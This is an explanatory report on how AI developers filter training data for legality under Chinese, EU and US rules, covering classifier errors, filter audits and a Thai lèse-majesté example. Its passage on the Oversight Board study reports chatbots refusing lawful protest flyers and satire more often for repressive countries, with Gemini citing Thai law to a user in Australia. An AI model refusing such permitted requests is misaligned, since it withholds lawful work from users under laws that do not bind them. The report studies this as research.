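# Whose law does a globally trained AI model learn when its training data is filtered for legality?

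## What does it mean to filter training data for legality?

Filtering training data for legality means removing illegal material from the corpus, the collection of text, images or other data on which developers train a model. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write by predicting text. They need trillions of words, most of which developers take from the public web. Some material there is illegal, including images of child abuse, pirated novels, leaked medical records and insults to monarchs.

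What counts as unlawful depends on the jurisdiction, meaning a country or region with its own law. An essay that American law protects can be a crime in Thailand, and developers commonly offer the same model in both countries. Whether that model reflects Thai law, American law or neither depends partly on the stage at which the developer applies the law.

### From a web crawl to an answer

The process starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it finds. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. They extract the readable text, discard duplicates, and drop pages that fail tests of quality or language. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes filters that cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, a loss of about 85%. Most of the removals had nothing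 to do with law. Rules of thumb about the form of the text removed 76% of the pool, and a filter for English removed another 2.5%. Filters on web addresses, which would normally include any list of banned sites, removed 0.9%.

A page can be missing from a corpus for many reasons, and illegality is rarely the main one. A legality filter, as used here, is any step that removes data because a law forbids its content, copying or use, whatever the mechanism. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) mentions a classifier that detects "policy-prohibited data". Such a phrase can cover a statute, a regulator's wish or a company's own preference, and the software would look the same in each case.

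The developer then trains the model on the finished corpus, starting with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the corpus piece by piece. This produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it anywhere. Post-training then teaches the model how to answer, including what to refuse. When people use the model, the developer can also add hidden instructions to each conversation and run an output filter, which checks requests or answers without changing the weights.

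Developers can apply the law to the training corpus, in post-training or through an output filter. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, compare the three by cost and depth. Changing the corpus has the deepest effect, but it means training again from scratch, which only a few well-funded organisations can afford. On their account, a model cannot produce information absent from pretraining unless later training or the user's prompt supplies it, though this is slightly too strong, since a model can sometimes infer a missing fact from related ones. Post-training also changes the weights, but more shallowly, and further training or a cleverly worded request can undo it. Controls during use are cheap and quick to alter, but they leave the model's knowledge unchanged. Ball and Hackemann report that Financial Times journalists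 watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Presumably an output filter had caught the finished text, and the model itself could still produce it.

A developer with users in many countries can vary an output filter by the user's location without changing the model's weights, but any change to the training data affects everyone who uses the resulting model.

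### Three kinds of unlawful data

Laws object to data on quite different grounds, and a developer who reports removing "illegal content" may mean any of them.

Some content is illegal merely to possess. Child sexual abuse material is the clear case, and a developer may commit an offence by storing it, whatever the model later does. Developers look for it with hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each file with those of known abuse images. Google's *Progress update* (2025) describes using hash-matching and classifiers on training datasets, and says that the company removed the instances it found before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Amazon found far more. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) puts its reports for 2025 in the hundreds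 of thousands, and says that Amazon removed the material before training. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, all of the roughly 380,000 reports from the first half of that year were matches to known material. Amazon deliberately sets a loose threshold, and a spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) acknowledged "a high percentage of false positives", so even this filter removes more than the law forbids. Countries disagree about the edges of the category, such as drawings, but hardly at all about its core, where it therefore matters little whose law applies.

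Whose law applies matters a great deal for content that is illegal to publish. Germany punishes public denial of the Holocaust, while the United States constitution protects it. Pakistan punishes blasphemy, and Thailand punishes insults to its monarch. Such laws are common. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, cites a UNESCO count of 160 countries where defamation is still a crime. These laws usually punish the act of communicating. A research library does not normally break the law by keeping a Holocaust-denial pamphlet, and a developer with a copy in a private corpus seems closer to the library's position than to the pamphleteer's. Removing such text is therefore a precaution against what the model might later write, unless a state regulates the training data itself, as China does by requiring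 it to reflect "core socialist values" (an example from the Global Network Initiative's *“Hard” Governance in AI Development*).

Other content, namely copyrighted works and personal data such as names tied to addresses or diagnoses, is illegal to copy or process without permission or some other legal ground. These restrictions apply to how people use the content, whatever views it expresses. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, describes such a filter. The developers removed a website's pages if its robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may access, blocked at least one AI crawler on their list. They also removed pages saved as far back as 2013, before most of those sites had any reason to object. This filter would remove both a royalist newspaper and a republican blog if each blocked a listed crawler.

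The law still leaves room for very different filters. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which extended the same project to images and audio, compared two ways of honouring opt-outs in MINT-1T, a large dataset that includes images. Keeping only material from domains already listed in a robots.txt database would have discarded roughly 96% of the dataset, while removing only material from sites known to have opted out discarded roughly 2%.

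A corpus can also be selected entirely by the right to use it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. The corpus's developers then ran classifiers over that text to reduce toxic content. The finished corpus therefore reflects both a rule about rights and a separate judgement about what people ought to read, and someone who looked only at the result could easily mistake a gap left by the toxicity filter for one caused by copyright.

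Official language can also blur the line between material that is itself illegal and material that is used illegally. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which includes a form developers use to describe their training data to the public, gives child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of protected works as examples of illegal content. Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime, and spreading terrorist content often is, but a protected work used without authorisation may be a novel whose content is entirely legal.

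### One page about the king of Thailand

Suppose a web page hosted in Virginia argues that the king of Thailand has too much money and too much power. In the United States, that argument is ordinary political opinion. In Thailand, Article 112 of the Criminal Code sets a prison sentence of three to 15 years for anyone who "defames, insults or threatens" the king, the queen, the heir or the regent, and the courts read those verbs broadly. *The unsayable* (2026), a report by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), counts at least 461 people prosecuted between May 2014 and July 2026. One of them, Mongkhon Thirakot, was sentenced to 50 years, later reduced to 46, for 25 Facebook posts. The posts included clips from an American comedy programme and a BBC documentary, both broadcast lawfully in their home countries. Thailand also banned *The King Never Smiles*, a critical book by the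 journalist Paul Handley, in January 2006, before Yale University Press published it that July.

Publishing on a foreign server does not reliably protect an author whom the Thai police can reach. Prachatai, a Thai news site, reported that the authorities charged Paul Chambers, an American academic at a Thai university, over a short text on a website hosted and run abroad. The Attorney General dropped the charge in May 2025 for lack of evidence that Chambers had written or posted the text, not because the website was foreign.

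Websites can handle this conflict by geo-blocking, which withholds an item from users who appear to be in a given place. Courts have had to judge whether geo-blocking is adequate. In August 2020 Facebook blocked access within Thailand to a million-member group that discussed the king, as the South China Morning Post's *Facebook may sue Thai government after complying with demand to block group* reported. Meta's standing policy, set out in *Global restrictions*, is that it may restrict a post in the country concerned if the post breaks only local law, and that it opposes demands to remove such posts worldwide. According to FIDH, Meta restricted at least 12,030 items at Thailand's request in the second half of 2025.

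A platform can separate country-specific restrictions from its own rules item by item, and can limit a restriction to one feature. In August 2026, Saudi Arabia asked Meta to restrict 183 accounts and pages. Meta's *Case studies* records that the company removed 92 of them for breaking its own rules and hid the other 91 only in Saudi Arabia. In Vietnam that month, Meta removed certain topics from a list of trending subjects, but users there could still search for the posts.

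A training run has no equivalent of blocking a page in one country. The developer either includes the page about the king or leaves it out, and the same weights then serve users in Bangkok and Boston. Including the page helps shape the answers users in Bangkok receive, while leaving it out also removes it for users in Boston, under a law that does not apply there. The decision is also hard to reverse. If Thailand repealed Article 112, a website could lift its block the same day, but a model trained without the page would need further training or would have to receive the text along with the user's question.

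One page hardly matters among billions, but a filter acts on a whole class of pages, and it is hard to remove every page that repeats the filtered content. FIDH's report, for example, reprints the slogan "We have lost faith in the monarchy". Police took a man from his home to a psychiatric hospital for posting a picture of himself in a shirt with that slogan. A model can therefore learn the criticism from an account of how the state punished it. A filter strict enough to prevent this would also remove much of the writing about the law.

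### Three senses of internalizing a law

People who worry that a model has "internalized" Thai law could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

People who say a model has learned a country's law might mean that it lacks what the law forbids. For example, it cannot set out the arguments against the king because its training data contained none. Ideally, a researcher would test this by training two models that differ only in the filter and comparing what they know. A refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge, because it may be declining to give an answer it could produce. Ball and Hackemann give reasons to expect such gaps, but their position paper doesn't test legality filters experimentally.

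Or they might mean that the model states that law as the answer to a legal question. For example, if a user asks what protections exist for free expression without naming a country, the model might describe the First Amendment or the Thai constitution. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, put 60 such questions to seven American and Chinese models, in English and in Chinese. When the models were told to give a single answer, 74.5% of the replies to English questions were based on American rules, and 53.3% of the replies to Chinese questions were based on Chinese ones. These results are good evidence about defaults in deployed systems but not about filtering, since the abundance of American text in English could produce the same pattern. A model that recites Article 112 correctly may also still write a protest flyer that breaks it.

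In the remaining sense, the model behaves as if the law bound the user. The Oversight Board used an internet address in Australia, where Article 112 has no force, to ask ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about various governments. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries, including Thailand, that actively punish criticism of those in power, and 14% of requests about five places that do not. When asked for a flyer against the Thai king, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not produce anything that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which forbid insulting a monarch.

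The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of why it refused, so the Gemini reply does not establish that the law caused the refusal. Taiwan has robust protection for speech, yet it drew more refusals than any of the other permissive places, so some of what looks like obedience to law may be a more general caution about sensitive subjects. The optional safety filters of the cloud services are an unlikely cause, because the Board had switched them off. The Board could not say whether the pattern came from the training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or some mixture. The Gemini reply does make it likely that the law was in the training data, since the model could name it and connect it with the king.

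## Which laws tell developers what to leave out of training data?

Like most speech laws, Thailand's Article 112 doesn't specify what AI developers should do with offending pages in their training data, so they have to guess. Only a few rules address the data directly, and China's are by far the most detailed. The European Union mainly requires developers to describe what they removed, and the United States leaves most of the question to companies and courts.

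### China's pass marks for a corpus

The main Chinese text is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard better known as GB/T 45654-2025. It came into force on 1 November 2025 and applies to "service providers", meaning any organisation or individual that offers generative AI to the public through a chat window or a programming interface. The standard helps to put into practice China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which cover services offered to the public in mainland China. The connecting factor, the fact that ties a matter to one country's law, is therefore the service and not the place of training. The measures would apply to a Californian company that opened a chatbot to the Chinese public, but not to a company that trained a model in Hangzhou purely for export.

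Providers must keep "illegal and unhealthy information" out of training data, which mainly means 29 types of risk in four groups. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values, including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and "harming the national image". Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are wrongs against other people, such as defamation and invasion of privacy. Much of this is unlawful almost everywhere, but some of the categories have almost no limits. An accurate report of a mining disaster could count as harming the national image, and each group ends with a catch-all for other violations of the same kind.

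The provider applies this list to whole sources before applying it to single pages. A source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset. Before collecting from a source, the provider checks a random sample of it, and if more than 5% of the content falls under the list, it may not collect from that source. After collection, it repeats the check on the collected data and discards any source that fails.

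If a news site has 100,000 pages and 6,000 of them (6%) fall under the list, the provider has to leave out the whole site, including the 94,000 pages nobody objects to. If exactly 5% fall under the list, the provider has to remove only those 5,000 pages.

The result also depends partly on chance, because the standard sets no sample size for this check. Suppose that 4% of a site's pages contain material covered by the list and the provider samples 200 pages. About 18% of the time, more than ten will be flagged, and the provider will drop a site that in fact complies. If it draws a fresh sample for the second check, the chance of dropping the site at one of the two checks rises to about a third.

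The 5% rule should affect specialised sites most. A general newspaper that criticises the Chinese government on one page in fifty will usually pass, while a site devoted to Tibetan exile politics or Chinese censorship will almost certainly fail. However, an open dataset counts as a single source, so a provider who downloads a large one can apparently test it as a whole, and may end up including sites that would fail on their own.

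Providers must filter all training data, even from sources that pass, using keywords, classifiers or human checks. An appendix sets out how an assessor can judge the result. People examine at least 4,000 random items for each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software is also used to examine at least a tenth of the data, with a threshold of 98%. This threshold may be higher because providers will often check the data with the same tools they used to clean it, which are unlikely to detect much that they missed before. Even the 98% threshold would allow 20 million documents with listed risks in a corpus of a billion.

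The keyword library must hold at least 10,000 terms, with at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider decides how to distribute the other 7,500. Because the standard doesn't list the terms, two companies can comply with it and still remove different pages, each guessing what officials want. Providers must also update the library at least once a week, which makes more sense for an output filter than for a corpus that a model has already learned from.

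The standard also requires a provider that needs foreign data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but gives no ratio. "Foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. An assessor can accept records that show either no foreign data or a reasonable mixture, so a corpus can be entirely domestic but not entirely foreign. This pushes developers towards text that mainland publishers and platforms have already censored, before the developers apply any filters of their own.

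The standard also requires tests of the finished model, which affect what a developer can remove from the training data and still pass. The provider writes at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out risky content. They cover 31 risks, the 29 already described and two that concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and may refuse no more than 5% of the second.

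The questions that a model must not refuse cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Without these questions, a developer could pass the refusal test by removing politics from the corpus and training the model to decline anything that sounded political. Instead, the model has to know enough about the political system to answer while avoiding the listed risks. Providers must also work to bring answers into line with "mainstream perception". In effect, a developer needs a corpus that includes acceptable accounts of these subjects and excludes unacceptable ones.

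### How binding is a recommended standard?

The T in GB/T means that a standard is recommended, not mandatory. The 5% rule and the duty to filter are in the main text, but the 96% and 98% thresholds, the size of the keyword library and the rules for the question banks are in an appendix "for reference".

The standard probably carries more weight in practice than its label suggests. Its introduction ties it to the filing system, which requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to register with the authorities. Officials and outside assessors can also use the standard as a reference, and a company that ignores it risks being unable to launch. Many of the companies concerned helped to draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and 01.AI, whose Yi-large model gave an answer about Xi Jinping that disappeared while journalists were watching.

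The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research institute that published the English translation, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in Chinese AI. Enforcement seems hardest for personal data. A provider needs consent from each person whose personal information it trains on, or another legal basis, and an assessor who samples 4,000 items should find none without either. No company that trains on the web could get consent from everyone named there. Political content is easier to police because an official can question the chatbot without seeing the training data.

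A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, deals specifically with data for pretraining and later training. CSET had found no public full text of the final version by November 2025, so outsiders have had to rely on a draft, the same two administrations' *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). Under the draft, providers attach a record of origin, such as a web address, to every item of data, then check for the same 29 risks and record what they find. The draft treats filtering as one way to reduce the chance that users can induce a model to produce forbidden content. If the final version keeps these provisions, Chinese developers will hold a log of which items they flagged. Researchers who study filtering elsewhere would want such a log, but the draft does not require providers to publish it.

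### The European Union's box for illegal content

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, to publish a summary of their training content using an official template. According to the European Commission, this applies to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, even if the model is free and open-source. As in China, the duty depends on where the model is offered, whether or not the Act's claim to cover training abroad holds up.

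In one box of the template, the provider describes in general terms how it removes content that is illegal "under Union law", for example with blacklists, keywords or classifiers. It need not reveal trade secrets. The Commission calls such measures "advisable" where the data is likely to include illegal material, but the template contains no list of risks and no minimum standard. A provider who wrote that it had removed nothing would seem to have met the duty to disclose, although it might be liable under another law.

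The template mentions only Union law. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, goes further and counts as illegal any content that breaks a member state's law, provided that the national law complies with EU law. Blasphemy, insults to heads of state and most defamation are matters for national law, so on a literal reading of the template a developer need not report whether it filtered for them. The EU has therefore, perhaps by accident, not required developers to account for 27 different sets of speech offences.

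The summary gives more information about what a provider included in its training data than about what it removed. Large providers list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by amount of content, but not the domains they blocked. If a newspaper isn't on the list, a reader can't tell whether the provider excluded it, never crawled it or took too little from it for it to make the list. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, won't check whether a provider used particular works either.

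EU rules have more force on copyright. Providers must have a copyright policy, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to meet that duty. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the Code's main measures. Companies that sign it agree to crawl only material they can lawfully access and to obey machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt, on sites anywhere in the world. If a signatory also runs a search engine, a site that refuses AI training should still be able to appear in its search results. Signatories also agree to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works. Europe and China agree on crawler opt-outs, since GB/T 45654 also forbids providers to collect pages that a site has closed to crawlers.

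The Code also requires signatories to keep their crawlers away from sites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale. A ruling in Madrid against a piracy site can thus change the training data of a model that people use in Brazil. But the Code is voluntary, and a company can try to comply in another way. xAI, for example, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Kyrychenko and colleagues therefore overstate the Code's reach when they argue that OpenAI could not sell its services in Europe if it trained on a pirate site run from a country such as Ukraine. They argue more convincingly that the system relies on trust, because any technical check comes only after someone reports an infringement.

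Privacy law can also restrict training data, but on a different basis, such as where a person lives. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of Italian users. Kyrychenko and colleagues recount that by the end of April, the company had responded by giving everyone in Europe, not just people in Italy, a right to opt out of the use of their data for training.

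### What developers have disclosed

How well the illegal-content box works depends on what developers write in it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised 242 checks for a completed template. Some concern transparency, such as whether the information is complete and clear, and others concern usefulness, such as whether an ordinary reader could find and understand the document. In January 2026 they looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They graded four they found from smaller developers, along with a Microsoft document that resembled the template but was not presented as a summary. The last column below gives the transparency score for the part of the template on opt-outs and illegal content.

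| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Opt-outs and illegal content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ | 100% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ | 92% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ | 99% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F | 52% |

The grades measure how well a developer filled in a form. A score of 100% in the last column doesn't show that a filter worked or removed the right things. Bria AI also had little to disclose, because it trained only on licensed data. The study shows that a good summary is possible, since small organisations managed it while the largest companies had published nothing the researchers could find. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) noted that OpenAI and Google had given only very brief descriptions of their training data in the documents that accompanied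 their models.

Developers published more summaries as enforcement approached, but the quality did not improve. On 7 August 2026, Blankvoort's group reported in the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 models lacked one. Most summaries earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The running count on the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page has since risen to 80 summaries found and 46 models without one.

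On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to produce a summary. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that week that the EU had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with its copyright rules and had contacted developers who had not published the form. The other questions Euractiv describes were about cybersecurity and safety, so the box on illegal content doesn't appear to be an early priority.

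Some newer EU law restricts what AI systems can generate without specifying what to leave out of their training data. Gao's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. A developer could comply at any stage, from selecting training data to filtering outputs.

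### The United States and the absence of a general rule

American federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse material, with no general exemption for training an AI model. Online services must report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know of it, but federal law doesn't require them to search for it, so Google and Amazon's scanning is partly a precaution. Unlike the Chinese and European rules, the possession law depends on where someone holds the files, so it would apply to a corpus stored in Virginia even if the developer offered the finished model only in Japan.

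Outside that area, no general American rule requires developers to filter training data for legality. Kyrychenko and colleagues write that the United States has no comprehensive federal legislation on training data, and that courts decide case by case whether copying for training counts as fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. One developer may filter out copyrighted books because it fears losing such a case, while another may accept the risk and keep them. Developers face even less legal pressure to filter political speech. A federal statute modelled on China's list of risks would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, so an American developer that removes lawful political text must be doing so because of its own policy, its commercial interests or another country's law.

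California's disclosure law, AB 2013, requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data and to state whether they cleaned or modified it and for what purpose. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, points out that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has challenged the law in court. A federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues, and on 18 November 2026 xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that refusal. By 28 November, the appeals court had not published a decision.

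Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that the Californian and European laws won't make companies accountable as long as the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset stay hidden. This objection applies especially to filters. A developer could truthfully say "We used classifiers to remove illegal content" without disclosing which country's law it had in mind, how the classifier applied that law, or how many lawful pages it also removed.

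Elsewhere in Asia, the rules on training content mostly concern copyright, and they conflict. South Korea's Copyright Commission has advised developers since 2023 to get permission for the works they train on. Singapore allows copying for data analysis if the developer has lawful access, and Japan reportedly permits training even on material from illegal sites.

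## What does a filter remove, and how does that change the model?

Developers have to use software to apply whatever law they have in mind, because nobody can read billions of pages. The software has little information besides each page's text and web address, whereas a court would also consider who published the page, why, and whether the publisher had a defence.

### From a law to a score

The simplest filter is a list of web addresses. A program compares each page's address with the list and drops any match, so a single entry can remove a whole site, much as China's 5% rule does. A keyword filter drops a page if its text contains a listed word, or more than a set number of them. Both methods take little computing power, and anyone who has the list can work out exactly why a page is missing.

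A classifier takes more work. People or a large language model label thousands of example pages as acceptable or unacceptable, and a small model learns to predict those labels. The small model then scores every page in the corpus, and the developer drops those that score above a chosen threshold. A low threshold catches more of the unacceptable pages but also removes more of the acceptable ones, so the choice depends on which mistake the developer considers worse. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) considered it worse to miss harmful pages, so in *Safety Pretraining* they scored each page for harm with two classifiers and used the higher score.

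The filtering method also affects what a censor can remove. Ball and Hackemann point out that lists of words and sites can easily remove particular facts or historical events, while classifiers can also remove abstract concepts and viewpoints. A keyword list could hide the name of a banned book about the Thai king, but it would take a classifier to remove disrespect for the king however it is worded.

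Developers can combine keyword filters with classifiers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched their training corpus for those terms. About 8.4% of the corpus documents contained enough of the terms to count as suspect, and the stricter version of the filter removed them all. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the suspect documents from the last stage of pretraining and cleared nearly half of them, which cut removals at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier added less than 1% to the compute used for training, so saving compute is a weak reason to rely on keywords alone.

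A filter that relies on keywords alone can remove court rulings, which are among the most clearly lawful documents. To test whether chatbots would summarise graphic but legitimate passages, *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) searched a federal supreme court's criminal rulings since 2000 using a list of obscene, sexual and violent words published by the stock-photo company Shutterstock. The list matched 648 long passages. A developer who used the same list to clean a corpus would drop the rulings that contain them.

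Classifiers handle context better and can learn, for example, that "virus" means one thing in a medical journal and another in a software manual. But whether a text is legal often depends on facts that aren't on the page. A damaging statement about a politician may be lawful because it is true, which a classifier can't check. A novel has the same text on a licensed site as on a pirate one. Germany's ban on Holocaust denial makes exceptions for teaching, research and news reporting, so a paragraph that is criminal in a pamphlet can be lawful in a textbook that quotes it. Whether speech counts as incitement often depends on what the speaker intended.

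A classifier can detect clues to these facts, such as tone, quotation marks or the kind of site. But it only predicts the label that an annotator, often another language model, would give after reading the text, so at best the filter applies the annotator's guess about what is legal.

Developers may not even ask annotators about the law. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that Reflection, an American company, used for a large open-weight model. The filters removed sexual content and sensitive personal information, and the report's description of them doesn't mention any country's law. Reflection plans more tailored detection of individual harms for future models.

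### Why most of the removed pages can be lawful

A filter with low error rates can still remove mostly lawful pages if unlawful pages are rare. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 pages, of which 5,000 are unlawful, and a classifier catches 95% of the unlawful pages and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful ones. It catches 4,750 unlawful pages and misses 250. It also flags 19,900 of the 995,000 lawful pages, so the filter removes 24,650 pages in all, about 81% of them lawful.

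This happens because lawful pages are so much more common, and the lawful share of the removed pages grows as the offence gets rarer. If only 100 of the million pages broke a law such as Thailand's Article 112, the same classifier would remove about 20,000 pages, and 99.5% of them would be lawful.

The developer can raise the threshold. Suppose there are again 5,000 unlawful pages, but the classifier now wrongly flags 0.2% of lawful pages and catches 70% of unlawful ones. It removes 5,490 pages, 36% of them lawful, and leaves 1,500 unlawful pages in the corpus. A company that fears prosecution will prefer the lower threshold, since a regulator may punish it for keeping unlawful pages and nobody is likely to complain that it removed lawful ones.

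Losing 24,650 pages shrinks the corpus by only about 2.5%. By comparison, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that one standard set of quality filters removes 97.9% of the original pool. Quality filters can also do more damage than developers expect. Reflection found that common rules of thumb about a page's form would have removed 80–88% of the mathematical, scientific and programming text it had selected from the web.

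The wrongly removed pages matter more than their number suggests because most of them are court reports, histories, news about censorship and other lawful pages that resemble unlawful ones. Suppose that 5,000 of the million pages discuss the forbidden subject unlawfully and 25,000 discuss it lawfully, and that all 19,900 wrongly removed pages are among those 25,000. The filter would then remove about 80% of the lawful discussion of the subject, and a general test of the model's abilities would probably not detect the loss.

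### An audit of filters in use

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that serve as output filters. They studied sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin in 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl. At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences. They also ran the guardrails on 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents.

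Two of the pretraining filters are word lists: a list of slurs from Hatebase, and the Shutterstock list that also matched the court rulings. The other two are classifiers, one from the Dolma corpus and the other HateBERT, trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The guardrails are Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic model called MD-Judge. The paper describes the three as coming from different continents, but MD-Judge's developers worked mainly at Chinese institutions, and only its base model, by the French company Mistral, is European.

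The systems often disagreed about which sentences were harmful. The study uses Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 0 means two systems agree no more than chance and 1 means they agree perfectly. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, but only 0.34 and 0.30 with Llama Guard. Both scored about 0.50 with the Shutterstock list, so these models often reached the same verdict as a crude list of sexual words. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

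Several systems did flag some of the same groups more than others. The table gives the share of sentences that the Shutterstock list and the guardrails flagged. "Cisgender" describes people who are not transgender.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
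| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The differences between these rates matter more than the rates themselves, because at least one pretraining filter had already flagged each of these sentences. So the Shutterstock list would not remove half of all sentences about men.

The most extreme result concerns sentences that mentioned Central Americans. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of them and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, against 26.2% for other regions. HateBERT flagged 0.4%. Since the Shutterstock list matches sexual words and HateBERT detects hate speech, this gap suggests that many of the sentences came from pornography or sexual advertising. If so, the problem lies partly in the web's content about Central Americans, though removing those pages would still not give a model anything better to learn from.

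Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. These figures measure something different from the 81% in the worked example, because the students weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, and nobody asked them whether it was lawful. Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which probably raised the figures. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. People from other countries might well have made different decisions, and text in other languages might have produced different errors.

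None of the four filters targets breaches of privacy or copyright, which a legality filter would also need to catch. These are two of the main legal risks in a corpus, and running all four filters would do almost nothing to reduce them.

### A maker's rules inside the filter

A maker's own rules shape what its guardrail flags as harmful. Each guardrail assigns a category to whatever it flags, and Llama Guard's 14 categories come from Meta's usage policy. Of its flags on sentences that had passed every pretraining filter, 35% were for intellectual property and 34% for privacy. An American platform company might expect to face legal claims over both.

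Qwen3Guard put 24% of its verdicts on the same sentences under "Non-violent Illegal Acts" and 23% under "Politically Sensitive" topics. One would expect the second category from Alibaba, given China's list of risks. The first category's name doesn't mention a country, so it is unclear whose law makes an act illegal. For MD-Judge, 75% of verdicts fell under "Representation & Toxicity", which comes from an academic list of 66 harms.

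The sample included a claim that the Democratic Party was using asylum to bring in large numbers of foreigners as voters. All three guardrails flagged it, but none of the pretraining filters did. A student wanted to keep it because removing it would mean the "loss of some political points of view". American law would normally protect the claim even if it is false and offensive, but a developer who used any of these guardrails to clean a corpus would remove it.

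The maker's influence on a guardrail is clearer in its categories than in its treatment of particular groups. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agree with each other more than with Llama Guard, which fits their shared Chinese background, but Stranisci and colleagues attribute the agreement to similar academic lists of harms. All three guardrails flagged sentences about Western Europeans unusually seldom. Qwen3Guard, made by a Chinese company, flagged 82.7% of sentences about East Asians, well above its average. The researchers conclude that the systems have converged on similar regional biases and do not simply favour their makers' regions.

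### What a model doesn't know

An audit shows what a filter would remove, but not how the removal changes a model. To test that, O'Brien and colleagues trained matched models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights), each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the full corpus and others on a corpus without the suspect biology.

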